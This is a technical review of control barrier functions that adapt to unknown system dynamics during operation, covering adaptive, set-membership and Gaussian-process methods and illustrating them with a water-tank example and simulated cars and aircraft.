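# Control Barrier Functions That Learn Unknown Dynamics During Operation

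## Barrier functions and what an inaccurate model does to them

A control barrier function is a mathematical test that keeps a controlled system within limits chosen by its designer, such as a minimum distance from the car ahead or a maximum level of liquid in a tank. A computer checks each action before the system carries it out, and alters any action that would take the system towards a limit too fast. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the standard introduction to the field, describes the method's use in cruise control, quadrotors, teams of robots and walking robots.

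The safety check uses a model of how the system moves to predict what an action will do. Such models are always somewhat wrong. For example, a robot may weigh more than its designer assumed, or a road may have less grip. Some researchers therefore correct the model while the system runs, using measurements it already collects. Whether the safety guarantee still holds depends on what the engineer assumes about conditions the system has not yet encountered.

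### The barrier condition

The state x is the list of numbers that describe the system at a given moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. The control action u is whatever the controller may choose, such as a steering angle. Most of the theory supposes that the state moves according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f is what the system does by itself and g is how strongly the action affects it. The designer also picks a function h of the state that is zero or more at exactly the states that count as safe. Those states form the safe set. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside for all later time, and "safe" in this literature means that the safe set has this property.

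The action influences how fast h rises or falls, because by the chain rule dh/dt = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), with ∇h the gradient of h. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that, for well-behaved h, a set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt is at least zero wherever h is zero. That is correct but awkward to build a controller on, since it demands nothing until the system is already touching the boundary. Some later methods required dh/dt to be at least zero everywhere, which would forbid a car ever to close the gap to the car in front. The modern condition, as Ames and colleagues set it out, lies between the two:

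dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly well inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all at the boundary. If at every state some available action meets this condition, h is a control barrier function.

The simplest case is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. The condition then ensures that h(t)e^(γt) never decreases, so h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt). If h starts positive, it can therefore approach zero but never cross it. The same comparison works for other choices of α. Ames and colleagues also report a converse. If any control law can keep a closed and bounded safe set invariant, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the set's boundary, then h meets the condition for some α, so in principle the condition rules out no such set.

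*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times one must differentiate h before the action appears. For example, the relative degree is two when h measures distance and a car's pedals set its acceleration. In such cases, a high-order barrier function applies the same kind of condition to h and its derivatives in turn.

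### The safety filter

Most controllers have a job to do besides staying safe. The usual arrangement leaves that job to some other source of actions, perhaps a human driver or a planning program, and puts a safety filter behind it. At each step the filter takes the desired action u_des and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The current state is fixed each time the problem is solved, so the constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic. The problem is therefore a quadratic program, which ordinary processors can solve many times a second. If the desired action already meets the condition, the filter passes it through. Otherwise, the filter returns the closest action that does, provided one exists. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (Panja, 2024) warns that the computer solves the program only at intervals,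 while the condition must also hold between them.

### A level that must stay at or below 1

The smallest useful example has one state and one action. Let x be the level in a tank, which must not exceed 1. Water flows in at a rate d(x) that may depend on the level, and the controller adds or drains water at a rate u:

dx/dt = d(x) + u, with h = 1 − x and α(h) = h

Then dh/dt = −d(x) − u, and the barrier condition becomes u ≤ 1 − x − d(x). At x = 0.8, with a known inflow of 0.3, u can be at most 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the controller has to drain at a rate of at least 0.1. The level can still rise at a rate of up to 0.2, and this limit shrinks as the level nears 1.

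Now suppose the true inflow is 0.6 at every level but the model still uses 0.3. The filter computes the same limit of −0.1, so the level can rise at 0.5 instead of 0.2. If the desired action always exceeds the filter's limit, the filter always returns that limit and the level obeys dx/dt = 1.3 − x. The level passes 1 after about 0.5 time units and settles at 1.3.

Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set, controllers that satisfy the barrier condition drive it back. In the tank, this holds for a passing disturbance, but under a lasting error of 0.3 the filter pulls the level back only to 1.3. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that under disturbances a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant in place of the original. This helps only if the designer left room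 between the line and the rim of the tank.

The repair is to plan for the error. The difference between the true dynamics and the model the controller starts with is the residual. A learning method estimates the residual from data, and an error bound e is a number that the gap between the estimate and the truth will not exceed. Suppose the model and the estimated residual together give an inflow of 0.3 at x = 0.8. The true inflow is then at most 0.3 + e, and the filter stays correct if it uses that figure:

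u ≤ 0.2 − (0.3 + e) = −0.1 − e

With e = 0.3, the limit is −0.4. Even if the true inflow is 0.6, the level now rises at no more than 0.2, which is what the barrier condition permits.

A margin e can keep the system out of states that are safe. If the estimate of 0.3 was right all along, a filter with e = 0.3 still holds the level at or below 0.7 in the long run, so nearly a third of the tank goes unused. A fixed worst-case margin makes this loss permanent, which is why Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, warn that robust methods may restrict a system too much. A large e can also require more drainage than the pump can deliver, which leaves no permitted action. The goal of learning during operation is to start with a large e and shrink it as measurements come in.

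Papers across the field use the same correction in different notation. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) works in discrete time and subtracts a margin from the predicted next value of h before testing it. Because a condition containing unknown dynamics can't be enforced directly, *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) enforces safety on a known reference model, then has to bound the mismatch between the reference and the real system. Every method needs e or a similar error bound. The correction is more complicated in systems with more dimensions, where an error in f requires a margin of up to e times the length of ∇h, and an error in g requires a larger margin the larger the action is.

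### A racing car with the wrong model

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which a barrier filter with the wrong model did worse than no filter. The simulated car races down a cluttered track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. Its tyres can lose grip, its steering takes time to turn and its motor lags. The researchers tested a planning program alone and with each of two filters, on 200 track layouts at each of two speeds. They counted a run as unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

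| Setup | Unsafe at 3.5 m/s | Unsafe at 4.0 m/s | Successful at 3.5 m/s | Successful at 4.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1 | 12 | 172 | 168 |
| Planner with a barrier for a kinematic model | 58 | 70 | 122 | 55 |
| Planner with a barrier built on learned dynamics | 0 | 0 | 166 | 169 |

A kinematic model describes how a car moves when its wheels roll where they point, and leaves out tyre saturation and lag. With the high-order barrier built on that model, 29% of runs were unsafe at the lower speed and 35% at the higher one. At 3.5 m/s the planner alone had almost no accidents, so most of the 58 accidents with the filter happened because it overrode actions that would have been safe.

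Vamsi and colleagues attribute the failures to the model, because the guarantee applied to dynamics that differed from the car's. That is very likely the main cause, but the comparison does not isolate it, because their filter also differs from the conventional one in other ways. It is an integral barrier, which treats the action as part of the state and chooses how fast to change it. Its h is a neural network that classifies a state as safe only if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated through the learned dynamics, would still avoid a collision. Above 4 m/s, 4.37% of the states that were clear of the obstacle failed this test, compared with 0.34% below 1 m/s. An inaccurate model can therefore cause errors both in predicting dh/dt and in determining which states belong in the safe set.

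The learned dynamics had a median error in predicted position of 8.5 cm after one second, and the networks stayed fixed once the car was driving. The simulated friction was then lowered from 1.0, the value in the training data. At a friction of 0.85, on 16 layouts, the planner alone was unsafe in 3 runs and the filtered car in none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe in 7 runs and the filtered car in 1. A barrier filter can evidently tolerate a moderate model error. But at 6 m/s the front tyres saturated, the computed effect of steering on the wall barrier changed sign, and the filter steered the car into the wall.

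### Why measurements alone cannot supply the error bound

The data alone cannot determine e. In the tank example, suppose the controller has measured the inflow without noise at levels 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and that some curve d passes through all three values and equals 0.3 at x = 0.8. Adding the term c(x − 0.5)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.7) to d gives a new curve that fits the data just as well, because the term is zero at every measured level. At x = 0.8, the new curve differs from d by 0.006c. With c = 1,000 the inflow there is 6.3, and a larger c can make it as large as we choose. The same construction works with a million measurements, because the product can include a factor for each measured level.

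Both curves are smooth, so assuming smoothness does not help without a numerical limit on how fast d can change. Even an exact measurement of the inflow at the current level helps little, because the level moves before the next measurement and, without that limit, the reading may be useless a moment later.

Milanese and Novara (2002) note in *Set Membership Estimation of Nonlinear Regressions* that when an unknown function is estimated from noisy data, "no finite bounds can be derived" without information on regularity and noise. Similarly, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm that tunes a controller by trying out settings can be sure of trying only safe ones. Statistical models can hide this need for assumptions. A Gaussian process returns a mean prediction and a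 standard deviation at every input, but the standard deviation depends partly on a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that the designer chooses beforehand. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that turning the standard deviation into a bound on a fixed unknown function takes further assumptions.

The method needs a regularity assumption, which is a limit, set before any data arrive, on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be. Data can refute such a limit but never confirm it. Milanese and Novara fitted a model to 2,000 measurements from a water heater and assumed that the gradient of the unknown function, suitably scaled, never exceeded 1.49. Given their limits on the noise, the data were compatible with any bound above about 1.1. The data would have ruled out a bound of 1.0, but no number of measurements could have shown that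 1.49 was large enough. In lecture slides from two years later, Milanese and Novara (2004, *Set Membership Identification of Nonlinear Systems*) cite Karl Popper's point that assumptions that fit the present data may still fail on future data.

Methods that learn during operation differ mainly in which assumption they make, and there are five in common use.

- The engineer knows the equations and lacks only some constants in them, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, so that e shrinks as the estimates of those constants improve.
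- The residual has a bounded kernel norm, which limits how sharply it can vary by the standard of a chosen kernel and lets a Gaussian process supply e as a multiple of its standard deviation.
- The residual has a known Lipschitz bound L, so that its value changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs and each measurement restricts what can happen nearby.
- The dynamics may change over time, but only more slowly than a known rate or by switching among regimes that the engineer has listed in advance.
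- The data represent the situations to come well enough that e holds in a stated share of them, and the designer accepts a bounded rate of failure in place of certainty.

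## Assuming known equations with unknown constants

For many machines, physics fixes the form of the equations and leaves only a few numbers open. The resistance to a car's motion, for example, follows much the same formula for every car, and only the coefficients differ. An engineer can then write the dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

where f, F and g are known functions and θ is a list of unknown constants. In cruise control, the resistance at speed v is roughly f₀ + f₁v + f₂v². The three coefficients make up θ, and F contains the matching terms −1/m, −v/m and −v²/m, with m the car's mass.

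This assumption removes the obstacle described at the end of the previous section. If an engineer knows that the tank's inflow is the same at every level, one exact measurement determines it everywhere, because curves that agree at the measured levels but differ elsewhere are ruled out. Under this assumption, a filter can also keep the system safe from the first moment without ever determining θ.

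### Cancelling the unknown term

Taylor and Ames proved this in 2019 with what they call an adaptive control barrier function, h_a. Take a single unknown constant θ, and let θ̂ be the controller's current estimate and θ̃ = θ − θ̂ its error. The true rate of change of h_a is

∇h_a·(f + Fθ̂ + gu) + (∇h_a·F)θ̃

The controller can compute the first part but not the second, which contains the error. The proof therefore follows a composite function, which is h_a minus half the squared error divided by a gain:

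H = h_a − θ̃²/(2Γ)

The adaptation gain Γ is a positive number that sets how fast the estimate responds. Because θ is constant, the error changes only when the estimate does, so

dH/dt = ∇h_a·(f + Fθ̂ + gu) + θ̃(∇h_a·F + (1/Γ)dθ̂/dt)

If the estimate follows the update law dθ̂/dt = −Γ∇h_a·F, the second bracket is zero whatever the error is. The remaining terms on the right-hand side are known, and the filter sets u to keep their sum at zero or above, so H never falls. If H starts at zero or more, h_a is always at least θ̃²/(2Γ), so the system stays safe.

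H does start at zero or more if the initial error is at most c and the gain satisfies

Γ ≥ c²/(2h_a(x₀))

With several unknown constants, Γ is a matrix and its smallest eigenvalue must meet this condition. In Taylor and Ames's example, the safe set runs from −1 to 1, h_a = 1 − x², x₀ = 0.2 and c = 5. Then h_a(x₀) = 0.96, so the gain must be at least 25/1.92, or about 13. Their simulation uses 26. A system needs faster adaptation if it starts near the boundary or with a poor estimate.

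In the tank example, suppose the inflow is 0.6 at every level, the first estimate is 0.3 and the level starts at 0.5. With h_a = 1 − x and c = 0.3, the smallest permitted gain is 0.09. Since ∇h_a·F = −1, the update law raises the estimate at a constant rate of 0.09, and the filter requires u ≤ −θ̂. If the desired action always exceeds that limit, the level rises at a rate of 0.3 − 0.09t and peaks at exactly 1 after 3.3 time units. Doubling the gain lowers the peak to 0.75. In the previous section, a filter that kept the wrong value of 0.3 let the level settle at 1.3.

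The estimate equals the true inflow at the peak and then keeps rising, so the filter drains the tank faster and faster. The update law is a poor estimator because it doesn't use prediction errors. It moves θ̂ in the cautious direction, at a speed proportional to the effect of θ on h_a. Taylor and Ames point out that the estimates need not converge or even stay bounded. In practice, they limit the excess caution by making h_a constant wherever the system is more than a chosen distance inside the boundary. The gradient is zero there, so the estimate doesn't change until the system comes within that distance.

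### Why the usual relaxed condition fails

The ordinary barrier condition lets h fall at a rate of up to α(h). Taylor and Ames instead require the estimated rate of change of h_a to be at least zero. They cannot use −α(H) as the limit because H contains the unknown error. Using −α(h_a) would allow too fast a fall, because h_a is at least as large as H.

Their counterexample is the system dx/dt = θ + u with h_a = 1 − x². The update law gives dθ̂/dt = 2Γx. Consider the action u = −θ̂ + ½xα(h_a). Under it, the estimated rate of change of h_a is −x²α(h_a), which meets the relaxed condition everywhere in the safe set. The state and the error then obey

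dx/dt = θ̃ + ½xα(1 − x²) and dθ̃/dt = −2Γx

The estimate rises while x is positive, which eventually drives x back through zero. Because the estimate always lags, it is too high by then and pushes the state out on the other side. Inside the safe set, the term that the relaxed condition allows enlarges each swing, because dH/dt is also −x²α(h_a), so H falls whenever x is not zero. Outside the set, the same term damps the swings.

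The two effects balance in a limit cycle, a closed loop that the system repeats forever. Taylor and Ames use Liénard's theorem to show that there is exactly one such cycle, that it is stable and that it extends beyond the safe set. With α(r) = 10r and Γ = 26, the values in their simulation, the equations reduce to the van der Pol oscillator, and x swings between about −1.16 and 1.16. The system converges to this cycle unless it starts at exactly x = 0 with a perfect estimate. A larger gain does not prevent this. Other actions that meet the relaxed condition might stay safe, but this failure shows that the condition does not guarantee safety here.

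### The cruise-control simulation

Taylor and Ames tested the method on a simulated car following another at constant speed. The car had to keep a distance of at least 1.8v, a gap of 1.8 seconds. The three resistance estimates started at ten times their true values, so the model greatly overestimated how much the car would slow down by itself.

A simple speed controller with no filter came too close to the car in front. A conventional barrier controller with the wrong constants also came too close and missed the target speed. The adaptive filter kept the required gap throughout. A version that also adapted its speed control reached the target speed with no lasting error. It keeps two estimates of the same resistance because the update that improves tracking and the update that protects the gap may conflict.

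This was one simulation, and its formula for the resistance was exactly correct. The combined controller also had soft limits on acceleration, so it could exceed them at a penalty, although a real car cannot brake harder than its tyres allow.

### Getting closer to the boundary

A filter that never lets h_a fall, according to its own estimate, confines the system to an ever smaller region. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) criticizes both this restriction and the remedy of making h_a constant away from the boundary, which causes the constraint to switch on and off at the edge of the constant region. In the paper's example, dx/dt = −θ + u, the action then switches rapidly between zero and θ̂, a fault called chattering.

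Their alternative replaces the unknown H by a lower bound on it. If θ lies in a known set, and the controller keeps the estimate in that set too, the error never exceeds some number ϑ. Then H is at least h_a − ϑ²/(2Γ), which the controller can compute. For a barrier function that does not itself depend on θ, the new condition is

∇h_a·(f + Fθ̂ + gu) ≥ −α(h_a − ϑ²/(2Γ))

This ensures that dH/dt ≥ −α(H), which is the ordinary barrier condition applied to H. The filter can now let the system approach the boundary up to a margin of ϑ²/(2Γ). For a tank whose inflow lies between 0.3 and 0.6, ϑ is 0.3, so the margin is 0.5 with a gain Γ of 0.09 and 0.05 with a gain of 0.9. But a high gain also amplifies measurement noise and can cause oscillations, so raising it is an unattractive way to reduce the margin.

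The proof in the 2020 paper establishes that the level stays at or below 1, but the paper's claim that the system never enters the margin is too strong. At a level of 0.95, with the estimate still 0.3 too low, the filter allows the level to keep rising at 0.3. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez and Slotine, 2022) restates the theorem with only the bound of 1.

A better way to shrink the margin is to reduce ϑ. Lopez and colleagues do so with set-membership estimation, which keeps every value of θ that the data have not ruled out. Each measurement of the state, the action and the rate of change excludes the values for which |dx/dt − f − Fθ − gu| is greater than a tolerance D. Excluded values are never added back, so the bound on the error never grows. If a measurement in the tank puts the inflow at 0.58 and D is 0.05, the earlier range of 0.3 to 0.6 narrows to 0.53 to 0.6. ϑ falls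 to 0.07, and with a gain of 0.9 the margin drops from 0.05 to less than 0.003.

Lopez and colleagues simulated an aircraft flying a half loop without exceeding a pitch rate of 50 degrees per second. Two aerodynamic constants were known only to lie within given ranges. With set-membership estimation, the aircraft used 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate, and the ranges for the two constants shrank by 63.0% and 90.5%. Without the estimation, the robust adaptive filter was about as cautious as Taylor and Ames's version but did not chatter.

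The guarantee depends on D, which the paper describes as a tuning parameter that can also represent a bound on noise. If D is smaller than the real noise, the procedure may discard the true θ, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

### Data that can tell the constants apart

In a second simulation, the aircraft pitched up and down by 20 degrees, and the same two ranges shrank by only 16.5% and 77.3%. The pitch rate varied too little, relative to the lift, to separate the two constants. Similarly, the motion of a car at a steady 20 m/s can be used to find only the sum f₀ + 20f₁ + 400f₂, not the individual coefficients.

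The standard condition for ruling this out is persistent excitation. The motion is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and μ such that, for every time t,

∫ FᵀF dτ ⪰ μI, with the integral running from t to t + T

The symbol ⪰ means that the smallest eigenvalue of the left-hand side is at least μ, so the data in every time interval of length T vary enough to reveal an error in any combination of the constants. Standard estimators then converge to the true θ exponentially fast. But the condition has to hold forever, and a good cruise controller spends most of its time at a nearly constant speed, where the data vary little. The safety proofs above do not assume this condition.

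Cohen and Belta, in *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, need variety only once. Their controller stores a selection of past measurements and keeps fitting θ̂ to all of them. It integrates the equations over short intervals, so it has no need to measure rates of change. From the stored data it computes a number λ, which is above zero once they separate all the constants. The error is then at most

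ν(t) = ν(0)exp(−Γ∫λ dτ)

with the integral running from 0 to t. The filter subtracts a margin proportional to ν, which plays the part of e in the previous section. Until the data are varied enough, λ is zero and the margin stays at its initial size, which still protects the system.

The method also covers high-order barriers, provided that the unknown constants don't appear before the action does when the engineer differentiates h repeatedly. Unknown friction in a robot's joints usually meets this condition, because friction and motors both affect acceleration. An unknown current that carries a boat sideways violates it if h measures position and the action is thrust.

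So far g has been a known function, which rules out an unknown mass, one of the most common unknowns, because a heavier robot responds less to the same force. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) allows unknown constants in g as well as in F. Its filter starts with a set of possible values for the constants, guards against all of them, and uses data to shrink the set as the system runs. The paper illustrates the method on two simulated examples.

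*Safe and Stable Adaptive Control for a Class of Dynamic Systems* (Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2023) also deals with actuators of unknown strength, in linear systems with limits on the action. Its filter keeps a known reference model safe while adaptation brings the real system closer to the model. The guarantee is weaker at the start, because while the two still differ, it holds only if the real system stays far enough inside the safe set. The distance required depends on the largest mismatch during that period.

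### Constants that the actuators cannot offset

Some unknown forces act where no actuator can directly oppose them, which control engineers call unmatched uncertainty. The set of states the controller can keep safe may then depend on θ, so the barrier function h has to depend on θ too. This creates a new difficulty, because h changes whenever the estimate of θ changes, even if the system's state does not.

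Taylor and Ames handle this by designing the barrier for a modified system, in which θ is replaced by θ − Γ∂h_a/∂θ. The modified system therefore depends on the function the engineer is trying to find. Lopez and Slotine avoid this circularity by having the engineer design one barrier function for each possible θ, as if that θ were known. The controller uses the one that matches its current estimate. A second rule adjusts the gain. When a change in the estimate lowers h, the effective gain rises just enough to offset the loss in a composite function like H. When the change raises h, the gain falls or stays the same.

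The safe set that this method protects changes with the estimate, so the method ensures physical safety only if each of these sets lies within the states that are actually safe. The gain adjustment may also need a reset or damping to stay within its limits. Lopez and Slotine say that resets need further analysis, and show that with damping the method guarantees only that the system stays within a somewhat larger set. Their paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

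### The composite method of 2026

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, returns to the ordinary relaxed condition, with no margin, and changes the update law instead. The proof uses an energy function with three parts:

V_c = −ln(h/(1 + h)) + κV + θ̃²/(2Γ)

V measures the distance from the target state, κ is a weight, and the last part is the familiar error term. The first part grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the system cannot have reached the boundary as long as V_c is finite.

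The update law has three terms. The first moves the estimate in the cautious direction, as in the 2019 method, but multiplies the speed by 1/(h(1 + h)), which is 1.3 at h = 0.5 and about 99 at h = 0.01. The second serves the target, and the third reduces the difference between the measured and predicted rates of change. A further step keeps the estimate within a known bound on the size of θ.

Because of the growing factor, this method avoids the counterexample of Taylor and Ames, in which the estimate responded equally fast everywhere. Kamaldar shows that V_c can grow only at a limited rate, so it is finite at every finite time and h never reaches zero. The proof needs neither persistent excitation nor a minimum gain, but by itself it allows h to approach zero over time. Keeping h above a fixed positive value requires further conditions, including a large enough κ. The proof also assumes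 continuous time, whereas a real computer updates the estimate at intervals and cannot follow a factor that grows without limit.

In Kamaldar's cruise-control simulation, the car in front changed speed every 25 seconds. The composite filter kept the following car an average of 0.53 metres beyond the required distance, and never less than 0.17 metres beyond it. A robust filter kept it an average of 6.27 metres beyond that distance, and never less than 2.81. The resistance estimates did not converge, since the speed was nearly constant between changes, but the car stayed safe. In another simulation, a robot steered round an obstacle in an unknown wind. Its curved path was persistently exciting, and the estimates converged.

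The comparison favors the new method because the robust filter never learned and guarded against coefficients whose combined size was almost twice that of the true ones. A robust adaptive filter with set-membership estimation would have been a fairer baseline, since it also becomes less conservative as data arrive.

*Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (AL-Sunni, Almubarak and Dolan, 2025) also uses a quantity that grows without limit at the boundary, but adds it to the system as an extra state. A controller that stabilises the enlarged system keeps this state finite, which keeps the original system safe. The same update law then serves both safety and performance, and the engineer doesn't need to know a bound on θ. But the engineer must find a stabilising controller for a larger and more nonlinear system.

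### When F is wrong

All these proofs fail if F omits part of the dynamics. Suppose the engineer assumes a constant inflow, but a second pipe opens when the level passes 0.9 and the inflow jumps from 0.3 to 0.6. Every measurement below 0.9 fits the assumption, so the method of Cohen and Belta settles on 0.3 and its margin shrinks towards zero. With α(h) = h, the level then rises towards 1.3, as it did with the wrong model and no learning. New measurements only partly correct the estimate. If half the stored data come from above 0.9, the estimate becomes 0.45 and the level rises towards 1.15. The margin still shrinks, because ν depends on how varied the data are, not on how well the model fits them.

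Set-membership estimation does better in that it lets the engineer discover that the model is wrong. With D = 0.05, no constant inflow fits both sets of measurements, so the set of possible values becomes empty. By then the level is already above 0.9, and the theory does not specify what the filter should do next. The update law of Taylor and Ames can handle the second pipe as a jump in θ, provided the squared error after the jump is at most 2Γh_a, but only because the pipe has exactly the same effect as a larger θ.

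| Method | What the engineer must know, besides f and F | What an omitted term does |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Ames | g and a bound on the initial error | H can fall, since the update law does not cancel the term |
| Lopez and colleagues | g, a set containing θ, and D | The set becomes empty or closes in on a wrong value |
| Cohen and Belta | g, a set containing θ, and the order in which θ and the action appear | The margin vanishes around a wrong estimate |
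| Lopez and Slotine | g, a set containing θ, and a barrier function for each θ in it | The gain corrects for changes in the estimate but not for the term |
| Kamaldar | g and a bound on the size of θ | The term can make V_c grow without limit near the boundary |
| AL-Sunni and colleagues | g and a stabilising controller for the enlarged system | The controller stabilises a system that differs from the real one |

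Kamaldar proves that the composite method stays safe under any bounded error in the measured rate of change, however large, because such an error affects only the estimate, whereas an omitted force moves the system itself. An engineer can keep a guarantee by adding a margin e for that force, but in the tank, the engineer could not have determined how large e must be from measurements taken below 0.9.

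## Assuming a bounded kernel norm, with Gaussian processes

For many systems, nobody can write down the functions in F. A robot arm pressing on an unfamiliar surface is subject to forces that follow no short formula. Gaussian-process regression doesn't need these functions. It estimates the residual at each state from measurements at similar states, with an uncertainty that is small near the data and large far from them. In the example of the second pipe, the margin of Cohen and Belta shrank at every level, including levels above 0.9 that the water had never reached. A Gaussian process keeps the margin wide at those levels until it has measurements near them.

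In place of F, the engineer chooses a kernel and assumes a limit on the residual's kernel norm.

### Predicting from one measurement

A kernel k(x, x′) is a formula for how closely the values of the unknown function at x and x′ should agree. The most common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

It equals 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how fast it falls.

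Suppose the controller has N measurements y, with noise of variance s². Let K be the table of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, and k(x) the list of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x. The regression then gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at x:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The deviation depends on where the controller took its measurements but not on their values.

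Suppose the tank's whole inflow d is unknown. The controller has one exact measurement, d(0.5) = 0.3, and uses a length scale of 0.3. The kernel between levels 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.607, so the mean at 0.8 is 0.607 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.607²) = 0.80. The standard deviation is zero at 0.5. Far from 0.5, the mean returns to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

### What the norm limits

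To turn a standard deviation of 0.80 into an error bound, the engineer must know how many standard deviations the true inflow can lie from the mean. The engineer gets that number from the kernel norm. For a weighted sum of kernels centred on various inputs, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. Such sums and their limits make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. With the kernel above, a function of norm η never exceeds η in size, and its slope never exceeds η/ℓ.

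Any function that passes through the measured values has a norm of at least √(yᵀK⁻¹y). If the measured inflow is 0.3 at levels 0.5 and 0.6, this minimum is 0.30. If the inflow is 0.3 at level 0.5 and −0.3 at level 0.6, the minimum is 1.8, because the function has to fall steeply between the two levels.

If the norm of d is at most η and the measurements are exact, then at every level

|d(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(η² − yᵀK⁻¹y) σ(x)

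Fitting the data takes up part of the norm bound, and the remainder limits how far d can deviate from the mean elsewhere. This limit doesn't involve probability. In the tank, the single measurement takes up 0.09 of η², and the filter must allow for the largest inflow that the rest permits. The table gives the result at a level of 0.8, where the limit on u is 0.2 minus that inflow. Its last two rows add a second exact measurement, d(0.7) = 0.3.

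| Measured levels | Norm bound η | Mean | Deviation | Largest possible inflow | Limit on u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.74 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 4.15 | −3.95 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.28 | −1.08 |

If the inflow at 0.8 is 0.3, draining at 0.1 would be enough. With one measurement and a norm bound of 5, the filter requires draining at 3.95, and a pump that cannot drain that fast has no permitted action. The second measurement helps a lot because it is close to 0.8, but at a level of 0.95 the same two measurements still leave a deviation of 0.58.

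A norm of 5 is plausible. Suppose the second pipe opens gradually, so that the inflow rises from 0.3 to 0.6 between levels 0.89 and 0.91. Any such function has a norm of at least 4.5, so a bound of 1 rules this pipe out, but a bound of 5 allows for it. If the inflow jumps instead, no bound is large enough, because every function in this space is continuous. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know a large enough η in advance.

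### Noisy measurements

With random noise, the error bound holds only with a certain probability. It also has to hold at all states at once, because the noise in earlier measurements affects the filter's actions and therefore which states the system reaches. A bound proved for one state chosen beforehand would not cover them.

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, use a bound of this kind from a 2010 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most βσ at every state, for every action and after any number of measurements, where

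β² = 2η² + 300κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)

The quantity κ is the maximum information gain, the most the controller could learn about the function from N + 1 measurements taken in the best places. With N = 100, δ = 0.05 and κ = 10, β is about 1,150. Even where the measurements reduce the deviation to 0.01, the tank's filter must allow for an error of 11.5 in an inflow of 0.3. The norm hardly matters here, since raising η from 1 to 100 increases β by less than 1%.

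Later theorems are far tighter. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, also prove a bound for all inputs at once, with the multiplier

η + R√(2(κ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where R is the scale of the noise. With the same κ and δ, and with η and R both equal to 1, this is about 6.3, or roughly a 180th of the earlier figure. A norm bound of 5 raises it to 10.3, so the assumption about the norm again makes a real difference. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017), which derives a bound of the same family, calls the 2010 result "quite loose" for functions with a bounded norm.

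These theorems come from research on finding a system's best setting by trial and error, where researchers usually measure performance by regret, the total loss from the imperfect settings tried along the way. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) notes that Chowdhury and Gopalan's argument improved the regret bounds only by logarithmic factors. For a safety filter with a hundred measurements, those factors can determine whether any action is permitted. Castañeda and colleagues published five years after the tighter bound but still stated their guarantee with the older one. Their proof would also work with the newer multiplier, because it only needs a bound that holds everywhere at once.

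### A random draw or a fixed function

Some papers use much smaller multipliers because they interpret the probability differently. They take the Bayesian view, in which the unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The probability then applies across a large collection of systems whose residuals vary as the kernel prescribes, and it may be wrong for any one of them. Under the kernel-norm view, the function is fixed and only the noise is random.

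*Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) takes the Bayesian view, treating the unknown dynamics as a random draw from the prior. The rate of change of h at a given state and action then has a normal distribution, so a margin of 2.3 standard deviations is enough for the barrier condition to hold with 99% probability. This is much less than 1,150 or even 6.3, but the guarantee applies only to one state at one moment, and only if the prior is right. The paper leaves a version based on the kernel norm to future work.

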